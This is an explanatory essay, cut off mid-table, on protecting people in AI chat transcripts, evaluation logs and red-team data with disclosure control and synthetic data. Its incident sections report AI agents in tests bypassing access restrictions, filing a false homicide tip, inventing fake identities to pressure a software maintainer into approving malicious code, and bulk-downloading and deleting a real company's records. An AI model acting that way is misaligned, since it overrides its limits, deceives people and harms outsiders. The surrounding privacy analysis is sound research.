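# Can statistical disclosure control and synthetic data protect the people in AI evaluation logs and red-teaming datasets?

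## Whose personal data do AI evaluation logs and red-team datasets contain?

Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods that change data, or limit access to it, so that users can learn about groups without learning about identifiable people. Census offices and holders of medical records have long used it to decide what they can release. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now hold much less orderly personal data, which outside researchers want to study. One option is to treat this data as hospitals treat patient records, and in particular to replace it with synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble the real records. Whether that could work depends first on whose data the companies hold and how it got there.

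### What developers hold, and why outsiders want it

A transcript is the recorded text of a conversation between a person and an AI system, or of an interview that an AI system conducts with a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a set of such interviews from its Anthropic Interviewer tool. Any company that runs a chatbot accumulates transcripts as people use it, but researchers elsewhere have had to get them in other ways. WildChat, a public dataset, contains a million conversations between real users and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan exported and donated for payment. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies also prepare such logs for advertising and retain some under court order.

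An evaluation log records a test of an AI system. It includes the prompts, the system's outputs, its tool calls (requests to search the web, run a program or fill in a form) and everything the tools returned. Testing software writes these logs automatically, so they can grow very large. In a September 2026 review of security tests that had gone wrong, Anthropic described searching first about 141,000 records and then about 481 million. Single runs in the incidents it found involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody reads a collection that large in full. Anthropic filtered it for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that matched.

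Red-team data records attempts by people or programs to make an AI system misbehave. The people may be staff, volunteers or crowdworkers paid per task.

Developers can misread their own logs, which is a good reason to show them to someone else. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It attributed them mostly to operational failure, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. After reading the same logs more slowly, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real. A fourth incident came to light only because staff were assembling logs for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation and published the full log of one run so that other researchers can build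 on its analysis.

Other research needs a broad range of data. After a trial run on WildChat, Anthropic let outside partners use a tool called Anthropic Insights to study their own questions using Claude conversations. Red-team data helps people build defences. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. They expected readers to use the data to study what successful attacks look like, automate red teaming and train classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful text.

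### Identifiers and disclosure

Suppose a woman writes this to a gambling helpline's chatbot: "My name is Marta Velling. I was born in 1984 and I'm a school nurse. Harrow Creek only has the one school. My brother Tom has borrowed against his flat to cover his bets. This is the third time I've used this helpline." Each sentence carries a different risk.

A direct identifier is a detail that identifies a person by itself, such as an email address or the name in "My name is Marta Velling." Quasi-identifiers are details that do not identify a person alone but can in combination, such as the birth year and job in "I was born in 1984 and I'm a school nurse."

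Identity disclosure, also called re-identification, means linking a released record to a particular person. Even with her name deleted, someone who knows the town could identify her by combining her job with "Harrow Creek only has the one school". Attribute disclosure means learning something sensitive about a particular person from released data. "My brother Tom has borrowed against his flat to cover his bets" reveals Tom's gambling and debt, though he has never used the chatbot. Membership disclosure means learning that a particular person's data was in the original dataset. For the person who wrote "This is the third time I've used this helpline", that fact is sensitive even if a reader learns nothing else, because every transcript in the collection comes from a gambling helpline.

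Statisticians developed these terms for tables, where a quasi-identifier is a column that the data holder can find, coarsen or drop. Text has no columns, and a writer can express the same fact in many ways, which makes it hard to draw up a consistent list of quasi-identifiers, as Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) point out in *A False Sense of Privacy*. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) attempted a list for dialogue in *DialogPII*, reasoning that the usual American list of health identifiers suits formal medical documents better than speech. Their scheme has 19 types, including professions and social relations, such as a cousin or a boss, as well as names and numbers. It still covers indirect identifiers only in part, because annotators have trouble labelling them consistently.

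### Users and the people they write about

Zaman and Garimella used a language model to classify 1.24 million donated messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The median donor had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal information in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The per-turn rate is the one to compare with Zaman and Garimella's 34.5%, and differences in who took part and in what counted as personal data probably explain much of the gap. Neither study gives a rate for chatbot users in general. Zaman and Garimella's donors knew that researchers would read their histories, and people with more to hide may have declined to take part.

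How often people share personal data varies considerably with the subject and purpose of the conversation. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, more than 35% of turns included personal information when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. Of the conversations about health, 51% contained personal data.

Health conversations also give the clearest example of quasi-identifiers outnumbering direct identifiers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Direct clinical identifiers, such as medical record numbers, appeared in only 632 conversations, or about 0.35% of the total. Users far more often gave quasi-identifiers such as age, gender or occupation to put a health question in context. Software can easily find record numbers, but these details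 look harmless individually.

Although such data is rare, earlier analyses of WildChat and similar public collections found email addresses and even passport numbers, along with health conditions and locations, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025).

Personal details also accumulate within a single conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) counted an average of 9.11 personal attributes per conversation in HOPE, a set of real counselling sessions. People often revealed their sex, age or education incidentally, through a pronoun, a family role or a remark about work. The sessions were with human therapists, so the count is a better guide to intimate conversations than to chatbot conversations in general.

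Much of what users disclose is about other people. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 12.8% of turns included information about family or friends, compared with 12.9% for locations and 11.7% for the user's health. Business and project information appeared in 11.5%, and some of that will concern colleagues and clients. A user who pastes in an email thread or a CV also discloses information about everyone mentioned in it. These people have not accepted the terms of service and have no account from which to delete anything. Data donation does not solve this, because donors can consent only for themselves.

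### Red-teamers and the people they name

The dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 is still instructive, although the models in it are obsolete. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Workers wrote a short description of their planned attack and then talked to the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

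About 50 of these workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. That is a large sample of one person's writing, and it consists of requests for slurs, violence and fraud on topics the worker chose. Someone who recognised the writer could easily mistake these requests for the writer's own opinions. Anthropic's records evidently link attacks to workers, because the researchers counted each worker's attacks and estimated how skilled each worker was.

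Anthropic handled demographic data more carefully. Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a survey, and the published results include several counts of one: one non-binary person, one person of Middle Eastern or North African descent, and one with a vision difficulty. A statistical office would normally hesitate to publish such low counts. The danger here is small because the survey was anonymous and Anthropic could not link answers to attacks. This also meant that it could not examine whether a worker's background affected the kind of attack or its success.

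Red-team datasets can also contain personal data about the people an attack asks about. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks in which workers tried to extract personally identifiable information from the model. They used a regular expression, a search pattern for strings of a certain shape, to filter possible personal data out of the public version. When they read what they had removed, they found that the model had made up some of the addresses. They could not easily verify social security and driver's licence numbers, so they "erred on the side of caution" and removed those too.

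This was reasonable, but such a pattern is much better at finding social security numbers than gossip. A request for insults about a named schoolteacher, for example, has no fixed format to match. The person who prepares the data for release also repeatedly has to decide whether an address belongs to anyone, which is impossible to tell from the text alone.

The researchers wrote that they had decided to publish largely on their own because the field had no shared norms for releasing red-team findings. They acknowledged that they had probably missed the views of other experts and of the public. They judged that the benefit to research outweighed the potential harm, including the risk that someone would use the attacks to train a more harmful model.

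### Outsiders whom an agent meets during a test

The models of 2022 could only produce text, but an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can reach people who don't know a test is under way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a flaw to run commands on someone's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

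On July 18, 2026, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which concerned the homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

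Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police in October. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators," the department said, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Those families are among the people at risk from the release of evaluation logs. The log of that run presumably contains the details of the killing given on the page, including the street. In the published wording of the tip, a bracketed phrase replaces the street's name. Anthropic also left every organisation unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. The police department lost its anonymity the same day, when it issued a press release giving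 the name of the website and the minute the tip was submitted. With the website known, the street would probably be enough to identify one case and one bereaved family, so withholding the street's name matters more now than it did when Anthropic published its report.

Withholding detail also makes outside verification harder, because a verifier would need much of what the report leaves out. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told reporters that it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

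In other tests, agents have sought out particular people. The *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In the worst sequence, an agent researched the maintainers of an open-source software project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had contacted. Claude Mythos 5 attempted 43 runs and was responsible in nine of the ten with unsanctioned actions, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. Such a log mixes an agent's research on real programmers with the personas it invented to deceive them, and whoever prepares it for release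 has to tell the real people from the invented ones.

One log can contain data about very many outsiders. Anthropic reports that in an incident from the September review, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target of its exercise, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The log of such a run may hold details of people who never spoke to a chatbot, and a search for the names of users or testers would not find them.

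## How do the holders of patient records limit disclosure before sharing them?

Hospitals and drug companies already hold most of their data in columns, which gives them a large advantage over AI developers. Their standard procedure for limiting disclosure relies on this format. The fullest account, *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (2015), divides the procedure into eleven steps. It is an appendix to a report on sharing trial data by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. In outline, the data holder removes direct identifiers, lists the quasi-identifiers, counts how many people share each combination of values and compares the resulting risk with a threshold. If the risk is too high, the holder makes the data less detailed and counts again.

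### Sorting the columns

Researchers rarely analyse names, email addresses or phone numbers, so the holder deletes them or replaces them with random values. Researchers do need a way to link each patient's records, so the holder usually replaces the patient number with a pseudonym, a code that means nothing outside the file. The Institute of Medicine treats the risk as 1 if a direct identifier is left in the data, and as close to zero once it is removed.

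Quasi-identifiers need different treatment because they are often what researchers want to study. A column counts as an identifier only if its values are stable enough to recur, they differ between people, and an attacker can find them out. Blood glucose readings do not count because they change constantly. A diagnosis of breast cancer does not count in a file that contains only breast cancer patients. Whether an attacker can find out a value depends on who the attacker is. A neighbour knows someone's age, ethnicity and number of children, while a stranger has to rely on public registers, newspapers, social media or data brokers.

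The Institute of Medicine suggests that two analysts classify the columns independently. If their agreement falls below 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, a larger group should settle the list. The experience of Roller and colleagues suggests that this would be a demanding standard for dialogue. A fixed list, such as the one in HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, avoids this work but can miss columns such as occupation and ethnicity.

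### Counting the people who look alike

Records with the same values on every quasi-identifier form an equivalence class. In an invented table from the Institute of Medicine, five records belong to men born in 1967. Someone who knows that a particular man is in the table, and knows his birth year, has a one in five chance of picking his record. In general, each record in an equivalence class of f records has a 1/f risk of being identified this way. A file is k-anonymous if every equivalence class contains at least k records, so that no record has a risk above 1/k.

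This assumes that the attacker knows the person is in the data. If the attacker doesn't know that, the risk depends on how many people in the whole population share the combination. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Bass, 2020) calls this number F. Suppose a hospital file contains four men of a certain age from a district where 200 men of that age live. Each of the 200 has a 4/200 chance of being in the file. If he is in it, the attacker has a 1/4 chance of picking his record. Multiplying the two gives 1/200, and the same reasoning gives 1/F for any group. Since F is at least as large as f, the risk is never higher than 1/f and is often much lower.

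Holders seldom have records for the whole population, so they have to estimate F. This is hardest for people who are unique in the file, because they may or may not be unique in the population. Using 1/F also assumes that participation is secret, which it often isn't. Parents who sign a consent form for a study of teenage drug use know that their child is in it, and some trial participants post about their treatment online. A crowdworker might likewise tell friends about being paid to attack a chatbot. When others know that a person took part, the holder should use 1/f for that person.

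The holder then needs one figure for the whole file. Maximum risk is the risk of the most exposed record, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest class. Average risk is the mean over all records. A class of f records, each with a risk of 1/f, adds 1 to the sum, so average risk equals the number of classes divided by the number of records. The two measures can differ greatly. If a file of 100 records has nine classes of 11 and one record that matches no other, its average risk is 10/100, or 0.1, but its maximum risk is 1.

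For public releases, the Institute of Medicine recommends measuring the maximum risk across records, because someone who wants to embarrass the data holder needs only one success and will go after the easiest target. Average risk suits data shared with researchers under contract, where anyone in the data might be the target, but it can hide a few people who are completely exposed. The Institute therefore proposes a stricter version in which no record may have a risk above 0.33, which rules out unique records and matching pairs before the holder calculates the average.

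### Where the 0.09 threshold comes from

The usual threshold for published clinical trial data is a maximum risk of 0.09, or about 1 in 11. The European Medicines Agency (2016) adopted this threshold in guidance for drug companies, whose clinical reports it publishes online. The agency cited the Institute of Medicine's recommendations and earlier releases of health data. According to PHUSE's *Rare Disease Clinical Data Sharing* (2025), a white paper from an association of clinical data specialists, Health Canada uses the same baseline.

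The number comes from a rule for printed tables. Statistical offices have long withheld any count, such as the number of men aged 30 to 35 in a district, that falls below a minimum. The Institute of Medicine found that the most common minimum was 5, which corresponds to a risk of 0.2. Some offices used 3, some US bodies 11 and some Canadian ones 20, and the highest it found was 25. The sensitivity of the data doesn't explain the differences well, since official recommendations went as low as 3 for HIV data and 5 for abortion data. The Institute of Medicine concluded that there was no agreed threshold.

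So the 0.09 threshold is a convention, and nobody derived it from the harm that re-identification causes. The European Medicines Agency calls it conservative, but the Institute of Medicine's own scale sets a stricter threshold of 0.05, or groups of 20, for data that anyone can obtain without restrictions or tracking. The agency makes readers register and accept terms that forbid re-identification, which may justify a higher threshold, but it tells companies to assess the risk as they would for any public release. It also lets companies choose another threshold if they explain why. PHUSE mentions 0.05 as a possible choice for highly sensitive data.

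The arithmetic is approximate, because 1/11 is 0.0909, slightly more than 0.09. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, one report, on the haemophilia drug Alprolix, blacks out the medians and extreme values for every subgroup of 11 or fewer, which in effect requires groups of at least 12.

When only approved researchers can use the data, such as in a secure research environment, the holder can also allow for the chance that no one attempts an attack. The overall risk is then the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. PHUSE cites proposed probabilities for a deliberate attempt that range from 0.05, for researchers with little motive and strong controls, to 0.3, for moderate motive and moderate controls. If the probability of an attempt is 0.3, an overall risk threshold of 0.09 allows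 a success probability of up to 0.3 (0.09/0.3), so groups of about three are enough instead of 11. The attempt probabilities are expert judgements, and the required group size depends directly on them.

Accidental recognition is easier to estimate. If a proportion p of the population has a disease and a researcher knows 150 people, the chance that the researcher knows at least one patient is 1 − (1 − p)^150. For a disease that affects one person in 2,000, the chance is about 7%. The formula treats researchers as random members of the public, but PHUSE points out that people who request data on a rare disease may well be specialists with their own patients in the file.

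### Changing the data until it passes

If the measured risk is above the threshold, the holder has four main tools. Recoding, also called generalisation, replaces a value with a broader one. In the Institute of Medicine's table, the five men born in 1967 become part of a group of eight when five-year bands replace birth years. The same would work for Marta Velling, the school nurse who wrote to the gambling helpline. She is alone in any table that lists birth year, occupation and town, but many others might match her if the table described her only as a health worker from her county who was born in the 1980s.

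Suppression removes a value or a whole record. It suits the few outliers who would otherwise force the holder to coarsen everyone's data, but readers can infer something from the gap. In PHUSE's example, the holder of data from a breast cancer study blanks out the details of the most unusual participants, and a reader can reasonably guess that the men are among them.

Perturbation changes values slightly at random, for example by adding noise to a measurement or swapping values between similar people. Subsampling releases only a random part of the file, so an attacker can't be sure the target is in it.

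To disguise dates, the holder picks a random number of days for each patient and shifts all of that patient's dates by that number. The intervals between visits stay the same, so researchers can still see that a side effect began nine days after a dose. The European Medicines Agency advises against using the same shift for every patient in a study, because anyone who worked it out for one patient could then recover everyone's real dates.

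The holder usually has to repeat this process several times. In the Institute of Medicine's table, replacing birth years with decades lowers the average risk from 0.59 to 0.33, and then removing some records lowers it to 0.22. The maximum risk stays at 1 after the first change because one record is still unique. Sometimes no combination of changes both meets the threshold and keeps the data useful, so the holder has to renegotiate with the researchers either the threshold or how useful the data must be.

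The procedure has two weaknesses that matter particularly for AI developers. One is that it has no good way of handling free text. PHUSE recommends removing investigators' verbatim comments and keeping only standard codes for each event. In one set of nine reports that the European Medicines Agency analysed, seven had their case narratives (prose accounts of individual patients) blacked out entirely. Drug trial reports remain useful without this text because the tables carry most of the results, but a transcript consists of free text, so removing it would remove the data itself.

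The other weakness is attribute disclosure. All five men born in 1967 in the Institute of Medicine's table had a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect a heart attack. An attacker who knows that a man born that year took part learns about his test without finding his record. A refinement called l-diversity guards against this by requiring at least l different sensitive values within each group. The European Medicines Agency's 2016 guidance advised against l-diversity because it removes too much of what researchers want to learn, although PHUSE reports that some companies now use it. The Institute of Medicine leaves the problem mainly to ethics committees, which can examine a research plan for stigmatising conclusions, but nobody reviews a plan when the data is public.

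### Why a series of visits is a fingerprint

Limiting disclosure is easiest when each person has one row describing one moment. Patient records are usually longitudinal, meaning they follow the same person over time, and each visit adds a date that someone else may know.

Suppose 25 patients in a file share a birth year, sex and region. The risk for each is 1/25, or 0.04, well under the threshold. Now suppose the file covers two years, all 25 were admitted once for a hernia and once for a broken wrist, and an attacker knows the month of both admissions for one of them. There are 24 × 24 = 576 possible pairs of months. If admissions are evenly spread, each of the other 24 patients has a 1 in 576 chance of having the same pair, so the expected number of other matches is 24/576, or about 0.04.

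The first figure of 0.04 is the attacker's chance of picking the right record. The second is the expected number of other patients who could be mistaken for the target, so the target is unique with a probability of about 96%. In a real hospital, most of the other 24 patients would not have had both admissions, which would make the target even easier to find.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much detail the holder would have to give up:

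| What the attacker can match, besides birth year, sex and region | Other patients expected to match | Average chance of picking the right record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0.04 |
| Year of one admission | 12 | 0.08 |
| Year of both admissions | 6 | 0.16 |
| Month of one admission | 1 | 0.63 |
| A five-month gap between the admissions, after date shifting | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Month of both admissions | 0.04 | 0.98 |

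Only the first two rows are below 0.09, so the holder could publish only the year of one admission and nothing about when the other took place. Date shifting helps less than it might seem to, because it hides the months but deliberately preserves the gap between admissions, and only 19 of the 576 pairs have a wrist admission exactly five months after a hernia admission. With three or four visits, the series of gaps would soon be unique too.

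Events cause the same difficulty as dates. PHUSE notes that the combination of side effects that one trial participant experiences is often unique. Merging side effects into categories broad enough to make the groups sufficiently large would leave the data with hardly any value. Many companies therefore calculate the risk from demographic columns alone and handle the rest by rule, for example by deleting rare or stigmatising events. A reported risk of 0.09 may therefore leave out the details that an acquaintance would recognise.

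The pseudonym links a patient's records from one visit to the next. The European Medicines Agency acknowledges that this link probably raises the risk of re-identification, but also that the data loses much of its value without it. The agency tells companies to decide case by case whether to keep the pseudonym. AI developers have the same choice with user accounts. A code for each account would let researchers study how someone's use of a chatbot changes over months, but it would also let an attacker combine everything the person had mentioned in that time.

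### When the attacker used to live there

The obvious remedy is to drop the pseudonym so that nobody can link one visit or survey round to the next. Mitra, Blanchard and colleagues (2020), in *Confidentiality challenges in releasing longitudinally linked data*, tested this on the UK's Wealth and Assets Survey, which asks the same households about their property, savings and debts in successive rounds, or waves. They were concerned about an attacker who had belonged to a household in the first wave and left by the second, such as a former partner.

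The former partner knows the household's finances in the first wave and can easily find its record there. Total wealth alone was almost enough to identify the record, since the 1,486 households that had split had 1,478 different values. If the file links the waves, the former partner can follow the link to the second record and read what has happened since.

Mitra and colleagues then removed the links and had their imagined attacker search the second wave for households with the same unchanging details. With three details (type of area, type of accommodation and number of bedrooms), the attacker found 56 households with certainty. Adding the number of children and the type of household raised this to 563, or 38% of the total. A former partner would very likely know these details.

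An attacker can learn a household's approximate wealth without identifying its record if all the candidate records show similar wealth. Mitra and colleagues counted the households for which a randomly chosen candidate had at least an even chance of being within 5% of the true figure. They found 130 when the attacker knew three details about each household and 897 when the attacker knew five.

These numbers are probably too high for a real attack, because the search covered only the 1,486 split households. A former partner who couldn't tell which of the second wave's 20,165 households had split would face many more candidates. Even so, cutting the links failed to protect many people, and it made research on change over time impossible.

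Leaving the links in place and altering the sensitive value worked better. Mitra and colleagues tried swapping each split household's second-wave wealth with that of a similar household, and separately tried replacing it with synthetic data, a value drawn from a statistical model. The attacker could get within 5% of the true wealth of only 40 households after swapping and 56 after synthesis. An analysis of who receives inheritances still led to the same main conclusions, though with more uncertainty about some estimates.

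This protection covered only one variable, total wealth, in a file that had 537 variables in its second wave. A former partner who followed the link could still read everything the statisticians had left unaltered, including any sign that someone new had moved in.

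## What is synthetic replacement, and how is it done?

Synthetic replacement means putting invented content in place of some or all of a real record. The idea dates from 1993, when two statisticians proposed versions of it in the same issue of a journal. Donald Rubin wanted to release generated records, while Roderick Little wanted to keep the real records and replace only the risky values. Mitra and colleagues used synthetic replacement on a small scale with households' wealth.

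### Fully and partially synthetic data

Rubin started from multiple imputation, a technique for filling gaps in surveys. When a respondent skips a question, statisticians fit a model to the people who answered it and draw a plausible answer from that model. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) explains that Rubin extended this method from skipped questions to people nobody had interviewed.

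Suppose a survey asks 1,000 of a town's 50,000 adults about their income. Rubin would treat the other 49,000 as people with missing answers, generate an answer for each of them, and publish a random sample of 1,000 from all 50,000 adults. On average, 20 people in that sample would be survey respondents with their real answers, so an agency that wants no original answers in the file has to replace those too. In practice, the agency can pick new people from the list it used for the survey and generate answers only for them.

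The agency then repeats the process and releases several versions of the file. A researcher can run the same analysis on each version and see how much the results vary, which shows how much uncertainty generating the incomes added. With only one version, the researcher would treat the generated incomes as if someone had measured them. Statisticians needed another ten years to work out the formulas for combining the results from the different versions.

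Data of this kind is fully synthetic. Its main drawback, as Reiter points out in *Synthetic Data*, is that it can contain only what is in the model. If carers earn less than other people but the model leaves out caring, carers in the synthetic file will earn as much as anyone else with the same recorded characteristics.

Little's version, partially synthetic data, depends less on the model. The US Federal Reserve has used it since 1997 for its Survey of Consumer Finances, where it replaces the dollar amounts most likely to identify someone. The US Census Bureau replaces quasi-identifiers in high-risk records of people living in places such as prisons and shelters. In the synthetic version of another survey, on income and participation in government programmes, the Bureau replaces the values of all but a handful of more than 600 variables.

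Each row of a partially synthetic file still belongs to a real respondent, no matter how many values the agency replaces. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) notes that the remaining true values may identify that respondent. Anyone who identifies the respondent this way can also read the other true values in the row.

Full synthesis removes this direct link but not every risk. Reiter gives the example of a file with four yes/no variables in which only one person has "no" for all four. If the agency generates records using the frequencies in the real file, a synthetic record with four noes proves that a real person has those values. In *An overview of synthetic administrative data for research*, Kokosi, De Stavola and colleagues describe a spectrum from synthetic data that reproduces only a file's format and the distribution of each variable, which needs little or no disclosure control,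 to data that also preserves complex relationships between variables, which is more useful but needs strict control.

K-anonymity, the hospitals' method of counting people who look alike, does not work well for fully synthetic data. Drechsler and Haensch observe that a unique combination of values in a synthetic file may be common in the real file or absent from it. A synthetic file could therefore fail a k-anonymity test without exposing anyone.

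### Generating a record visit by visit

Many generators build a record one piece at a time. The Census Bureau did this for its Longitudinal Business Database, which gives the payroll and staff numbers of every US business establishment with paid employees since 1975. According to Reiter, the usual tools were unsuitable because the data comes from tax files, where the law protects even the fact that a business filed, and because some businesses are so much larger than the rest that disguising them would have required a great deal of noise. The bureau and the tax authority would release only a synthetic version to the public.

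The bureau modelled the first variable, then the second given the first, then the third given the first two, and so on:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₚ | x₁, …, xₚ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds for any set of variables in any order, so the hard part is estimating each factor. The bureau used standard regression models for this, and other agencies have used decision trees.

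In patient records, time supplies a natural order. Theodorou, Xiao and Sun (2023), in *Synthesize High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model*, built a generator called HALO that works much as a language model does, except that it predicts the next visit instead of the next word. It starts with fixed details such as sex and birth year (s), continues with the visits (v₁, v₂ and so on), and finishes with a code that ends the record. For a patient with three visits, the probability of the whole record is:

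P(record) = P(s) × P(v₁ | s) × P(v₂ | s, v₁) × P(v₃ | s, v₁, v₂) × P(end | s, v₁, v₂, v₃)

HALO represents each visit as a long list of yes/no entries, one for every diagnosis, procedure or drug that might appear. It draws the entries one at a time, and the probability of each depends on all earlier visits and on the entries already drawn for the current one. One dataset that Theodorou and colleagues used had 9,882 different codes and an average of 34 visits per patient. HALO sorts numbers into ranges, so a heart rate of 93 becomes "90 to 100". After generating the record, the program picks a random number from that range. It does the same with the gaps between visits.

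The following example uses invented probabilities for a hospital with 100,000 patients:

| Step | What the program draws | Probability, given the steps above | Real patients who match so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed details | Woman born in the 1960s | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| Visit 1 | Diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| Visit 2, within three months | Prescription for blood pressure tablets | 0.30 | 600 |
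| Visit 3, within another month | Fainting | 0.05 | 30 |
| End | No further visits | 0.10 | 3 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.00003, so a synthetic file of 100,000 patients would contain about three records like this one. The probability of fainting depends on the earlier prescription. If the program drew each visit independently, patients who had never taken the tablets would faint as often as those who had, so a researcher could not detect the side effect.

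The last column shows why longitudinal records are hard to synthesise safely. The probability of a high blood pressure diagnosis is estimated from 10,000 real women, but the probability that the record ends after the fainting is estimated from only 30. A few more visits would reduce that number to one, and a program that only counted cases would then copy the rest of that woman's history. Few patients share a long history, which is also why a series of admissions can identify someone. Neural networks such as HALO learn from patients with similar histories as well as identical ones, which makes copying less likely but still possible.

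### What the available generators can do

Perkonoja, Auranen and Virta (2025), in *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, searched five databases for work up to May 2024 and found 39 methods in 36 studies. They looked for four abilities needed to generate realistic hospital data: preserving the order of events, producing both numbers and categories, reproducing missing values, and allowing patients to have different numbers of visits at irregular times.

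Only EHR-Safe, DSG, HALO and cLSTM had all of these abilities. Even some of these four may not, because it is often unclear whether a method has learned which values tend to be missing or merely leaves gaps where a patient had no visit. EHR-Safe was the only method that Perkonoja and colleagues could confirm does both.

None of the four has a privacy mechanism, a component that restricts what the generator can carry over from the real data. Eight of the 39 methods have one. Four of these eight use differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change what is released. Two add a penalty during training, and two add other kinds of noise.

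Theodorou and colleagues tested HALO's output for privacy. Such tests can reveal leaks that the testers thought to look for, whereas a privacy mechanism is meant to limit leaks in advance. Perkonoja and colleagues suggest that some developers may have assumed that random generation protects privacy by itself. Only about half of the studies tested for privacy. They expected newer methods to include privacy mechanisms, so the proportion of methods that have them may have risen since May 2024.

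Small sample size is another obstacle. Perkonoja and colleagues found that generators based on language models often need records from tens of thousands of patients. A company with a popular chatbot has far more users than that, but Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset came from only 324 people. A generator fitted to so few people would learn little besides their individual habits.

### Invented details in real clinical notes

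The methods in the review produce tables. For free text, hospitals have usually taken an approach closer to Little's, keeping the real note and changing the details that identify people.

The 2014 i2b2/UTHealth corpus is a standard collection for research on this. It contains 1,304 notes about 296 patients from the research repository of Partners Healthcare, a US hospital group. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports that annotators marked 28,867 identifying details, or about 22 per note, and that 43% of these were dates. Doctors' names appear 4,797 times and patients' names 2,195 times, so clinical notes, like chatbot transcripts, name many people besides the one they are about. Email addresses, which are easy for software to find, appear five times.

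*A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* describes two common ways to deal with identifying details. Entity masking removes the detail and usually leaves a label, such as "[hospital]". Substitution replaces it with a realistic alternative, which software can choose from lists of names and places using rules for each type of detail. Masked text is visibly incomplete, which can make it less suitable for developing language software.

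The creators of the 2014 corpus replaced identifying details with synthetic ones. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* reports that they labelled the details by hand and went further than the HIPAA list requires, for example by changing all years.

When a patient has several notes written over time, the replacements must be consistent across them. If Dr Hammond becomes Dr Price in one note, she must be Dr Price in the others too, or readers will think the patient changed doctors. All of a patient's dates must also be shifted by the same amount, as they are in tables. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes software that does this for nursing notes and discharge summaries. The software also changes years that appear alone, because a remark such as "CABG 1996" reveals when someone had a heart bypass and greatly reduces the number of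 people it could be.

Holders of such notes have not treated substitution as enough to justify publishing them without restrictions. Researchers must accept a data use agreement to get the 2014 corpus. The distributors of a similar corpus from 2016 have withdrawn it because of privacy concerns, according to *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*.

### Three ways to replace a transcript

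An AI developer can use substitution on transcripts too, but language models now offer two further options. This gives three forms of synthetic replacement:

- Surrogate substitution keeps a real record but replaces its identifying details with invented ones of the same type.
- Rewriting has a language model rephrase a real transcript so that it reveals less about the person.
- Full synthesis releases only new records, which come from a model that the developer has fitted to the real ones or guided with them.

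Here is what each might do to the message that Marta Velling sent to the gambling helpline:

| Version | Text | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "My name is Marta Velling. I was born in 1984 and I'm a school nurse. Harrow Creek only has the one school. My brother Tom has borrowed against his flat to cover his bets. This is the third time I've used this helpline." | Everything |
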